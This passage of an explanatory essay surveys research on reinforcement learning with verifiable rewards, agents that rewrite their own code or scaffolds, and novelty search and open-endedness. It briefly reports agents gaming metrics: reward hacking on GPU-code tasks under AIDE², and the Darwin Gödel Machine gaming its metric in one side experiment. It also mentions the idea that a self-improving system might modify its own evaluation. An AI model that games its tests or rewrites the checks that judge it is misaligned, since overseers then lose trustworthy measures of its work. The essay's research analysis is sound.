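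An intervention by Chen and colleagues provides better evidence. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. The model could still learn to avoid the failed answers because they gave wrong answers a reward of $-1$ and didn't subtract the group average. A refined method, which gives more weight to problems with more room for improvement, matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks. Pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, or from 16 to 19 of the 30 problems, and by at most 0.4 percentage points on the other three. So the method mainly helped by avoiding the losses. Each result comes from a single training run.

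### How a model gets its first success

If standard RLVR can't learn from a problem until an attempt succeeds, the way the first success happens matters, and it may be an accident. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a geometry problem for which a model wrote only the correct answer, "40", and received the full reward. Because the checker ignores the reasoning, training can reinforce a shortcut as readily as a valid solution. The study trained Qwen2.5-Math models on problems of different difficulty. Problems that the base model solved some of the time produced the largest gains, and training on easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full set. Training on a single hard problem sometimes helped but often made the model worse.

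A teacher can also supply the first success on a problem. Cai and colleagues had a model attempt each problem 256 times to find the problems at or just beyond its limit. They then trained the model on a small number of worked solutions written by a teacher, applied RLVR, and repeated this cycle three times. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed every attempt, 226 became solvable.

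The worked solutions brought in outside information, so the checker alone didn't produce these gains. Some of the baseline scores are also suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues report that one model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, scored 0% on its first attempt at AIME 2024, while DeepSeek reported 86%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning to finish an answer within the length limit or to put it in the expected format. Some of their figures are also inconsistent. For another model, they report 86 unsolved problems, but their percentages work out to 53.

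Tools give an agent another way to succeed at new tasks, because it can gather information that it doesn't have at the start. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", an agent must search for the director's name, then use that name to search for the nationality. An agent limited to one search per attempt can't do this, however many attempts it gets. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions with a search tool, then gave it 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five searches per attempt.

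Of 100 chained questions like this one, the base model could solve 77 and the trained model 81, with five gained and one lost. On questions that required two independent searches, the number solved rose from 82 to 86, again with five gained and one lost. Luck alone would produce a combined split of ten gains and two losses about 2% of the time. A third copy, trained to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 questions, could solve only 73 of the chained ones. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do, and on this evidence the expansion is real but small. They also conclude that the improvement came mainly from how the agent used the retrieved text rather than from what it searched for.

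### Longer solutions from more reliable steps

A model can also learn to solve long problems by getting better at short ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that performs each step correctly 30% of the time. It solves a problem with five independent steps with probability $0.3^5 \approx 0.24\%$. If training raises the success rate per step to 70%, that probability rises to $0.7^5 \approx 17\%$, even though the model never practised a five-step problem.

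They tested this with four invented systems of algebra that the models were unlikely to have seen before. One encodes numbers as letters, and another combines moves of a Rubik's cube. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families trained only on single operations and were then tested on 800 problems that required two to five operations. Of the problems a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained version solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of 60%, which is far too high to be luck. A model's success on whole problems also correlated with the product of its success rates on the individual steps, at 0.69 to 0.96. Some single-step skills got worse, especially in the Llama and Gemma models.

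Wang and colleagues count these as new abilities, but the results could also mean that the base model already had them. At a success rate of 0.24%, the base model would have about a 27% chance of solving the five-step problem within 128 attempts and a 91% chance within 1,000, so by pass@1000 it already had the ability. Whether training adds ability or reliability therefore depends partly on how many attempts researchers allow.

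This distinction matters little in practice for longer problems. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time would need about 29 billion attempts on average to solve a 20-step problem, while at 95% it would need about three. The base model gives the full solution a tiny probability, as it does almost any text, but making each step more reliable can produce abilities that no realistic amount of sampling from the base model would have revealed.

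AlphaZero is an extreme case. Its network began with random weights and would not have beaten Stockfish even in 256 million games, but training against the fixed rules of chess made it stronger than Stockfish. So a fixed checker alone can't explain the losses that Yue and colleagues found. They are better explained by current RLVR's fixed set of problems, few attempts at each, and continued training on problems the model already solves. AlphaZero always had opponents at its own level, while a model with a fixed problem set eventually faces mostly problems that are too easy or too hard to learn from.

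| Study | Attempts that the base model failed | Later solved at least once | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 256 | 38 of 265 | Luck could explain many of the gains |
| Cai and colleagues | 256 | 226 of 538 | A teacher supplied worked solutions |
| Zhai and colleagues (chained questions) | 64 | 5 of 23 | Few problems |
| Wang and colleagues | 128 | 22.6%, at least one time in eight | Invented tasks with separable steps |

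### Beyond checkable tasks

Exact checking works well as a training signal when it takes little enough compute to run millions of times, is correct, and covers everything that success requires. The rules of chess meet all three conditions. Lean does too once someone has stated the theorem correctly, although writing the formal proof can be a large project. An answer checker for maths problems takes little compute and is almost always right about the answer, but it doesn't check the reasoning.

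Most work doesn't meet these conditions. Yang and colleagues give creative writing, open-ended questions and complex tasks for agents as examples. Several answers may be good, and their quality can depend on context, preferences or long-term consequences. Developers can train a reward model to imitate human judgements, but its score is only a proxy. A system that improves under exact checkers can become broadly capable only if what it learns transfers to tasks those checkers can't judge.

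Transfer between similar tasks is well supported. In the invented algebra, what was learned on short problems carried over to longer ones. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, training on competition maths raised the first-attempt score on MinervaMath, a set of undergraduate problems in maths, physics and related subjects, from 24.4% to as much as 39.4%. They attribute part of the short-term gains from RLVR to better formatting and instruction following. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, learning to search did not increase the number of solvable maths problems, which stayed at 84 of 100, with three gained and three lost, though 200 training questions may have been too few for a wider effect.

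The evidence for transfer to tasks without an exact checker is weaker. OpenAI described its 2025 Olympiad model as a general-purpose reasoner not trained specifically for the competition, and one of its researchers said the same reinforcement learning system helped train ChatGPT Agent, according to The Decoder. Grading a prose proof requires an expert, so this suggests that skills can spread beyond what a simple checker rewards. But OpenAI didn't disclose how it trained the model, which may also have learned from human or model graders.

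DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a clearer case because DeepSeek described its rewards. Training on maths, programming and other checkable problems made it a strong reasoner, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages, and it did less well at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek then built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, using additional examples and reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. R1-Zero may still have improved on its base model at writing and open-ended questions, so DeepSeek's decision to build R1 doesn't prove that reasoning skills fail to transfer. Researchers could measure the transfer directly by training a model against exact checkers alone and having people compare its essays or advice with the base model's, without knowing which is which.

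## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own code

RLVR improves a model by changing its weights. An agent can also improve with its weights frozen, by rewriting its scaffold. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) classifies self-improving agents by whether they change the model or the scaffold. It describes scaffold changes as usually faster and easier to undo than model changes, but less stable. Rewriting a scaffold is ordinary programming, so a coding agent can rewrite its own scaffold.

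### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with benchmark scores. Their system starts with an archive that holds one simple coding agent. This agent has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. Each of 80 iterations then follows the same steps:

1. A fixed program picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance. If the chance were exactly proportional to the score divided by one plus the number of children, an agent with a score of 30% and no children would be three times as likely to become a parent as one with a score of 50% and four children.
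2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's benchmark run and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts about 50 more, and the strongest agents on SWE-bench attempt a further 140.
5. The child enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase.

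A child can therefore enter the archive with a lower score than its parent. Its score affects only how often it becomes a parent. This lets the search get from a score of 60 to 100 even when every route passes through 58. The best SWE-bench agent's lineage included two such drops in score, at iterations 4 and 56.

The score on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks from real Python projects, rose from 20% to 50%, about as high as that of the best open-source agent built by people and verified by the benchmark's maintainers. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used for selection and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

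We would expect the lower figure on the full benchmark, because the final agent was picked for the best of many noisy scores. Polyglot has 225 tasks. If the final agent solved 38% of the original 50 again, it solved about 29% of the other 175, compared with about 14% for the starting agent. The gain on tasks not used for selection was then about 14 points instead of 24. The SWE-bench figure has no such correction, because it comes from the tasks used during the search.

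Zhang and colleagues also tested each finished agent on the other benchmark. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0% before it evolved, a gain that could be chance on a few hundred tasks. Most Polyglot tasks involve a single file, so the tools an agent needs in a large project may not improve its score there.

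Two ablations, or runs with one part removed, did worse than the full system on both benchmarks. In one, the original agent wrote every new agent, so better coding never led to better self-editing. Scores rose early and then levelled off. The other had no archive, so each new agent had to build on the latest version that still worked, and one poor edit held back the edits after it.

The agents could not edit the language model, the benchmark, the archive's rules or how parents were chosen. In the main runs, the scores reflected real programming, but in a side experiment on hallucinated tool use, the system gamed its metric.

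University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) discusses this system and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor that picks parents by how well their descendants score. The paper argues that a self-improving agent can only get as good as the test that scores it. This is right about selection, since a test can't rank candidates that all get the maximum score. But a narrow test can produce ability beyond what it measures, as when the agent selected on SWE-bench doubled its score on Polyglot, which played no part in its selection.

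### Hyperagents: editing the procedure that proposes changes

A better coding agent is better at editing itself because both tasks are programming. In *Hyperagents*, a project of Meta and several universities, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that getting better at other tasks, such as writing poetry, doesn't generally make an agent better at rewriting its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also used a handwritten procedure, which no agent could edit, to decide what to change next.

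The DGM-Hyperagents system puts two agents in one program. The task agent does the work, such as judging a research paper. The meta agent reads the code and the results of earlier versions and can edit anything in the program, including itself. The archive and the choice of parents work much as before.

Programs that edit their own improvement methods are older than language models. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that could rewrite the heuristics it used to solve problems. Its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive changes by hand. DGM-Hyperagents uses fixed tasks and scoring code in place of the user.

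On Polyglot, the system raised its score on the full benchmark from 8.4% to 26.7%, roughly matching the Darwin Gödel Machine without any handwritten procedure for coding. A second experiment covered paper review, where the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a paper, and robotics, where it wrote reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but in the held-out test it had to raise its body as high as possible, which it does best by jumping. The scores below are medians of five runs on held-out tasks.

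| System | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| DGM-Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| DGM-Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| DGM-Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Existing solution made by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

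The gain in paper review is smaller than it looks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. A note in the system's memory records how often one version was right about accepted papers and how often about rejected ones, and those figures imply that about half the papers had been accepted. Random guessing would therefore score about 0.5, and the system scored about 0.21 higher. The confidence interval for the system's score, 0.590 to 0.750, includes the existing reviewer's score of 0.630.

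The ablations have a similar weakness. With a fixed meta agent, the median run still scored zero on paper review after 100 iterations, so it probably never solved the format problem. The original meta agent was therefore very poor, and a very poor improver is easier to replace than a good one. DGM-Hyperagents did not significantly outperform the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted by hand, but with five paired runs, the statistical test could reach significance only if it was one-sided and the same system won all five pairs.

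### Moving the improver to a new task

To find out whether the meta agent had become a better improver, Zhang and colleagues used it on a task it had never worked on, grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems. Their measure, imp@k, is

$$\text{imp@}k(M, A) = J(A_k^*) - J(A),$$

where $M$ is a meta agent that can't change during the test, $A$ is the task agent it starts from, $J$ is the score on held-out problems, and $A_k^*$ is the best of the $k$ new agents that $M$ produces, as chosen on validation problems.

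The original meta agent made no gain on grading in 50 attempts. Programs from the earlier paper-review and robotics runs also started at zero, but after 50 attempts their best descendants scored 0.630. When Zhang and colleagues transferred the evolved meta agent and task agent separately, the meta agent gave a gain of 0.620 and the task agent gave 0.100, so most of what transferred was the method of improving. The evolved meta agents had written code to track scores across versions and kept notes on what had worked. One noted that a correction had gone too far, leaving a version that accepted 94% of papers and judged only 52% correctly.

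The advantage mostly disappeared in longer runs. After 200 iterations in which the meta agents could keep changing, the systems that started from transferred programs scored 0.640 and those that started from scratch scored 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience on other tasks made improvement faster, but there is no good evidence that it raised the final score.

The gain was also modest when the system started from a strong existing grader, ProofAutoGrader. Accuracy on the full grading benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. Zhang and colleagues state that the task distributions, language models and evaluation protocols stayed fixed, as did the method of choosing parents in the main experiments. They say their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

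### AIDE² and autoresearch

In July 2026, Weco, a company that sells automated research tools, announced a related system called AIDE², which adds an outer loop that rewrites the company's research agent, AIDE. Jiang's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* describes AIDE as a search through a tree of candidate programs that reuses and refines the promising ones. The results are Weco's own, as summarised by the consultancy Noqta in *AIDE²* (2026).

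The inner agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash and tried to improve programs for machine learning and other technical tasks. It could see one set of scores. The outer agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, proposed changes to the inner agent's code and kept a change only if the new agent beat the previous best on a second, hidden set of scores. A lookup table of the visible answers would not help. Every evaluation had a fixed budget in dollars, so an agent could not win by spending more.

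In eight days, the outer loop tried 100 changes and rejected about 90% of them. Seven versions became the new best. Some may have won by luck, as with the greedy rule in the TRUST experiments, so tests on other benchmarks matter more than the seven records. Noqta reports that the two strongest versions, AIDE47 and AIDE85, beat both the starting agent and Weco's production agent on three benchmarks that the loop had not used. Weco had tuned the production agent by hand for two years. Comparing eight days with two years overstates the loop's advantage, however, because Opus 4.7 didn't exist for most of those two years.

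AIDE85 had a new search policy and prompts 16 times shorter, which left more of the budget for experiments. It also cheated less on a separate benchmark of code for graphics processors, where the reported rate of reward hacking was 63% for the starting agent, 42% for the production agent and 34% for AIDE85. Nobody had instructed the loop to reduce cheating. Because cheating did not improve the hidden scores, the loop added warnings to the prompts, checked outputs and removed statistical outliers. The fixed criterion reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

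*Bilevel Autoresearch* adds an outer loop to Karpathy's autoresearch, in which an agent edits a small model's training code. The outer loop writes new search methods and inserts them into the inner loop while it runs. The goal is to reduce the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of validation text. The standard loop reduced this number by 0.009, and the version with the outer loop by 0.045. Both loops used the same language model. Adjusting the search settings without changing the method gave no reliable gain. But the outer loop uses extra computation, and the validation text also guides the search, so the fivefold difference may overstate the benefit on new text.

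### Selecting instructions on separate tasks

Some loops change only the written instructions that an agent reads. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) describes one called RSEA, which rewrites a short strategy, a list of skills and a set of procedures after each round of tasks. A rewrite replaces the best version so far only if it scores higher on a separate validation set. If no rewrite does, the agent continues with no added instructions.

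On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, RSEA raised the success rate from 64.6% to 69.3%. The largest gain was on tasks that involve examining an object, where success rose from 6.7% to 26.7% after the agent learned to use a desk lamp first. On three other benchmarks, RSEA did not differ significantly from the unchanged agent. For online shopping tasks, every rewrite lowered the validation score, so the loop rejected them all. For customer-service tasks, the validation score rose from 0.20 to 0.36, but the instructions selected by that score didn't help on the test tasks, where RSEA scored 40.0% and the unchanged agent 41.7%.

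Nguyen and colleagues attribute the method's reliability to its separate validation set. When they removed it and selected on the same tasks the agent learned from, the agent scored 100% on those tasks and 66.7% on new ones. The full method scored 67.3% on new tasks in the same experiment. The validation set thus barely changed the agent's actual performance on ALFWorld, but it prevented a score that greatly overstated that performance.

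RSEA's check is more clearly useful when a change does serious harm. Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method that rewrites its instructions without separate validation, scored 70.7% on ALFWorld but only 0.136 on the shopping tasks, where the unchanged agent scored 0.429. RSEA and Dynamic Cheatsheet differ in other ways too, but RSEA's check did reject harmful instructions on the shopping tasks.

### A stack of editable levels

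In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) used a single frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to play text-based games through a scaffold, rewrite that scaffold, and rewrite the strategy for rewriting it. The code that carried out this last task stayed fixed. Zhou also switched off the model's extended reasoning during play, so that longer reasoning could not explain the gains.

Progress rose from 11.6% to 44.6% in the game Crafter and from 40% to 65% in TextWorld, both tested on new random versions of the same tasks. The tests on tasks withheld from the search used Baba Is AI, a puzzle game. The evolved scaffolds raised scores there from 3% to 98% in one family of tasks and from 18% to 100% in another. In a third, which required several steps of construction, they scored 56% on the development tasks but 36% on the withheld ones.

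Rewriting the strategy added 19 points in TextWorld but made almost no difference on the withheld puzzles. In the hardest game, NLE, progress rose only from 0% to 0.2%. The model could not get far enough to produce useful feedback, so the loop had almost no basis for selection.

### What changed and what stayed frozen

| System | What could change | What stayed frozen | Gain during the search | Result on unseen tasks |
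|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Model, benchmark, archive rules, choice of parents | SWE-bench from 20% to 50%, Polyglot subset from 14% to 38% | 14.2% to 30.7% on full Polyglot, most of it unseen |
| DGM-Hyperagents | The agent's code and the procedure that proposes changes | Model, tasks, evaluation, choice of parents | Polyglot subset from 14% to 34% | Gains in coding, paper review and robotics, partly from fixing formats |
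| AIDE² (self-reported) | The inner agent's code | Models, outer agent, hidden scores, budget | Seven successive best versions | Gains on three other benchmarks |
| Bilevel Autoresearch | Training code and search methods | Language model and metric | 0.045 bits per byte, compared with 0.009 | The reported gain is on the loop's own validation text |
| RSEA | Written instructions | Model, agent's code, validation set | Customer-service validation score from 0.20 to 0.36 | Gain on ALFWorld, no significant change on three others |
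| Hierarchical Self-Improvement | Scaffold and rewriting strategy | Model, top-level code, evaluation | Crafter from 11.6% to 44.6% | Large gains in two puzzle families, a smaller one in a third |

In every row, the score rose while the criterion and the model stayed fixed, so a fixed criterion doesn't prevent a useful amount of self-improvement. But these experiments don't show whether the criterion or the frozen model is responsible when the gains stop, because none of them changed one while holding the other constant.

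### Whether the gains grow from round to round

The intelligence explosion Good described requires each system to be better than the last at making improvements. Benchmark scores are a poor way to detect this because they have a maximum. A system that starts with a score of 50% and halves its failures in each round goes to 75% and then to 87.5%. Its gain falls from 25 points to 12.5, although it halved its failures both times.

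Gains seem mostly to shrink as a run continues. Zhou found that the largest gain typically came in the first of five iterations. In the Crafter run, the score peaked in the fourth iteration and fell in the fifth. For AIDE², Noqta reports gains of 0.053 for AIDE47 and 0.042 for AIDE85 on a held-out benchmark of machine-learning tasks. AIDE85, the later version, had better hidden scores than AIDE47 but did no better on this benchmark. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept improving for longer than the version with a fixed editor, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have brought further gains.

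A better test puts successive improvers in the same position and compares what they achieve. Weco did this by using AIDE47 as the outer agent. AIDE47 levelled off after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the original outer agent, but did not reach a significantly higher level. DGM-Hyperagents showed the same pattern on maths grading, where the advantage was large after 50 iterations but not significant after 200. Reaching the same level in half the steps saves money and time but adds no capability. Weco concludes that the current system is not near an intelligence explosion.

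Two comparisons are too few to rule out growth under other conditions. Each compares an original improver with an evolved one and doesn't follow a series of generations. Both also keep the language model frozen, which may set the common level.

### How much comes from the scaffold

Zhang and colleagues took the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting and final scaffolds and ran them with different language models. The scores are on SWE-bench.

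| Language model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The evolved scaffold helped all three models, so its benefit was not limited to the one used in the search. But the gain can't be divided between the scaffold and the model, because each one's share depends on which we change first. Changing both, from the top left of the table to the bottom right, adds 39.5 points. If we change the scaffold first, it adds 30 points and the newer model adds 9.5, but if we change the model first, it lowers the score by 1 point and the scaffold then adds 40.5. The newer model did better only with the evolved scaffold, whose tools let it use its ability.

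Some of a scaffold's benefit may come from using more computation on each task. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents learned to edit files more precisely, but they also learned to make several attempts and have a language model choose the best. A person could give the starting agent several attempts without any self-improvement. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) therefore compares evolved scaffolds with simple methods that use the same amount of feedback and computation. Zhou summarises its result as evidence that evolved scaffolds may not beat these methods and can overfit severely.

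*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) divides a reported gain into overfitting, extra computation and better design. Suppose an evolved scaffold raises the score on the search tasks from 40% to 60%, but scores only 52% on new tasks of equal difficulty. Overfitting accounts for 8 of the 20 points. If the original agent reaches 47% on the new tasks when given as much computation as the evolved one, extra computation accounts for another 7. Better design accounts for at most the remaining 5. The study finds that overfitting or extra computation explains a large share of the gain from real scaffolds in many settings. It also finds that a held-out test alone isn't enough to judge whether an evolved scaffold is useful in practice. In the example, a held-out test would show a 12-point gain without revealing that 7 of those points came from extra computation.

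This criticism applies most strongly to the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose main comparisons don't match computation per task, and less to AIDE², which had fixed budgets. A scaffold can still add real ability. In one of Zhou's puzzle runs, the model wrote a path-finding algorithm into the scaffold, then chose the targets and let the algorithm navigate. An exact algorithm finds routes more reliably than a language model that works them out in text, but the model had to be able to write the algorithm and recognise where it would help. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe the Darwin Gödel Machine as limited by its underlying model, and suggest letting a future version rewrite the model's training script.

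## Whether a fixed objective holds back discovery

The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent descended from versions that scored worse than their parents. A search that kept only versions with a new high score would have discarded them. Some researchers take such cases as evidence that a fixed objective itself hinders discovery.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that reaching a hard goal often involves intermediate steps, which they call stepping stones, that score badly on that goal. They compare this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out. To get free, people must first push their fingers together, which looks like the wrong direction. Lehman and Stanley call an objective deceptive if following it leads the search into dead ends. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, they add that the more ambitious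 an objective is, the less useful its score is for choosing a direction.

### The maze experiment

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea with simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, using six sensors for the distance to walls and four for the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm made random changes to the networks and bred new ones from those with the highest scores. On the hard map, dead ends led close to the goal, while the real route first took the robot away from it.

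One search scored each robot by how close to the goal it finished. The other, novelty search, used the same algorithm and settings but ignored the goal when it scored robots. It rewarded a robot for finishing where no robot had finished before:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i).$$

Here $x$ is the robot's finishing point, $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are the $k$ nearest finishing points of other robots, past and present, and dist is the squared distance. With $k = 3$, a robot that finishes 1, 2 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours scores $(1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3$. One that finishes 10, 10 and 20 units away scores 200. A robot therefore scores higher in an empty corridor far from the goal than in a crowded dead end beside it.

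A run succeeded if a robot finished within five units of the goal. As a control, Lehman and Stanley ran the algorithm with parents chosen at random.

| Map | Novelty search | Closeness to the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not reported |

On the hard map, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than choosing parents at random. (The paper later reports 4 successes instead of 3 for rewarding closeness, which doesn't change the comparison.) On the medium map, novelty search and rewarding closeness both always succeeded, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials.

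Novelty search failed almost as often as the other search after two of the maze's outer walls were removed. A robot could then wander into the empty space outside and finish somewhere new without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search reached the goal on the enclosed map partly because the walls left few other new places to finish.

### A system that sets its own tasks

The history of technology also has stepping stones. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of microwave cooking, which came from people studying radar, not from people trying to heat food. But the radar researchers had an objective too, so the example supports pursuing many objectives at once rather than none.

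POET, the system that Enhanced POET extends, works like this. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, describe a program that invents obstacle courses for simulated two-legged robots and trains a robot for each course. It starts with flat ground and repeats three steps:

1. It makes random changes to courses on which the robot already scores at least 200, for example by widening gaps or raising stumps. It admits a new course only if the robot that starts there scores between 50 and 300, so that the course is neither too hard nor too easy, and it gives priority to courses unlike earlier ones.
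2. It trains each robot on its own course.
3. It regularly tries robots on one another's courses and replaces a robot if another does better.

One formula scores every robot on every course. A robot gains points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting its body or using its motors, and loses 100 for falling. It solves a course if it reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

POET solved courses that direct training could not. Wang and colleagues took three of its courses, with gaps, rough ground and stumps, and trained new robots from scratch five times on each. The best scores on the three courses were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The robots had learned to stop in front of dangerous obstacles, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

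In one run, POET trained a robot on flat ground, and the robot learned to move in a crouch. POET then copied it to a new course with small stumps, where the crouch made it stumble, and it eventually learned to stand up and jump. When POET moved the standing robot back to the flat course, it reached a score of 349, compared with 309 for the crouching robot after the same amount of training. These transfers between courses mattered most on the hardest courses. When Wang and colleagues switched them off, POET solved none of the courses in its most difficult category.

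The comparison with direct training favours POET, however, because it uses courses that POET had already solved. Direct training might solve other courses that POET would never reach. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee success on a task chosen in advance.

They also argue more broadly that no amount of competition at a fixed task such as Go will produce an AI that writes poetry and invents mathematics, so the environment has to change too, and ultimately the reward function. POET doesn't test whether the reward function has to change, because its courses changed while its reward formula stayed the same.

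### Why superhuman systems might need open-endedness

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer. A system is open-ended if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer. Let $\ell(t, T)$ be the observer's error in predicting product number $T$ after seeing the first $t$ products. Novelty means that a less predictable product always lies further ahead:

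$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)].$$

Learnability means that seeing more of the earlier products always makes a later one easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t < t' < T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t', T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)].$$

A television that shows random static fails the first condition, because an observer who has learned the pattern of the noise has nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, it fails the second, because the observer can't use earlier channels to predict the next one.

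Their argument that superhuman AI needs open-endedness has four premises:

1. A superhuman intelligence can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.
2. People accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so a superhuman system must be capable of it too.
3. A model trained on a fixed dataset isn't open-ended, because an observer who has learned the patterns in the data will eventually stop being surprised.
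4. Nobody is likely to collect a dataset in advance that teaches open-ended invention. Inventors learn by trying things and responding to the results, and they seldom record this process fully.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the fastest way to reach superhuman AI is to combine large pre-trained models with open-ended algorithms, which gather new data as they go, much as scientists do by running experiments.

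The second premise depends on who is observing. Hughes and colleagues note that an oracle who knew perfect play in Go would never find AlphaZero's strategies novel, even though AlphaZero plays far better than any human. If a system's discoveries became too difficult for people to learn from, it would no longer be open-ended to them, but it would be just as capable. The third premise describes models that learn passively from stored text, so it applies less well to recent models, which also train on their own attempts at problems or gather information with tools.

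Even if all four premises are true, they count against fixed data, not fixed objectives. Hughes and colleagues use AlphaGo as a leading example of an open-ended system, although the rules of Go and the definition of winning never changed. Their definition also needs a fixed criterion, because the observer must choose the measure of prediction error before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise, an observer could ignore what the system produced, invent something novel and learnable, and call the system open-ended.

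### Open search with a closed criterion

Both searches in the maze experiment counted a robot as successful if it finished within five units of the goal. Novelty search used this test only to decide when to stop. The searches differed in how they chose which robots to breed from, so the experiment shows that closeness to the goal was a bad guide for that choice, not that fixed criteria prevent discovery.

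Novelty search also relied on a fixed measure of difference. Lehman and Stanley compared robots by where they finished because the task was to reach a place, and they write that such a measure "must be fitted to the domain". When they compared robots by distance from the goal instead, novelty search solved the hard map in only 11 of 40 runs. Two robots at opposite ends of the maze then counted as the same if they were equally far from the goal, so the search could overlook an intermediate position that led to the goal.

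A better objective might also have solved the problem. If the first search had measured distance along the corridors instead of in a straight line, the dead ends would have scored poorly. But calculating that distance requires knowing the route, and nobody knows the equivalent route for an unsolved scientific problem. Lehman and Stanley's argument therefore applies most strongly to ambitious goals.

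A loop can avoid much of this difficulty by using separate rules for choosing which versions to build on and which to put to work. The coding agent's owners could archive a version that scores 58 and develop it further while still using the version that scores 60. They would replace the version in use only when a descendant did better on the fixed tests. Zhang and colleagues describe DGM-Hyperagents as open-ended in this sense, although its evaluation stayed fixed in their main experiments. They think a fully self-referential system should also be able to modify its evaluation.

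Constraints can hold back discovery because they apply to intermediate versions as well as the final one. A ban on network access could exclude a version that would have learned a useful technique from online documentation. A ban on editing tests is less of a hindrance, since a version that edits tests is unlikely to be a useful step towards better programming.

Hughes and colleagues warn that in a space as large as all of mathematics or all proteins, an open-ended system with no objective may produce little but obscure theorems or useless proteins. They say that directing such a system towards an objective without losing its open-endedness is an open problem.

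### When a benchmark runs out

A fixed objective can also stop being useful because a system has achieved it. In July 2025, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 very hard mathematics problems. If a self-improvement loop used a set like this as its objective, the score would have plenty of room to rise while the loop's candidates solved only two or three problems, but little room once they solved nearly all of them.

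Near the maximum, a benchmark of this size can barely distinguish one system from another. If one system could solve 97% of such problems and another 99%, the expected difference on 50 problems would be one problem. A loop that selected systems by this score would be choosing mostly by luck. At the maximum, as with the coding agent that passes all 100 tests, the score can't rank candidates at all, even if they differ greatly on harder problems.

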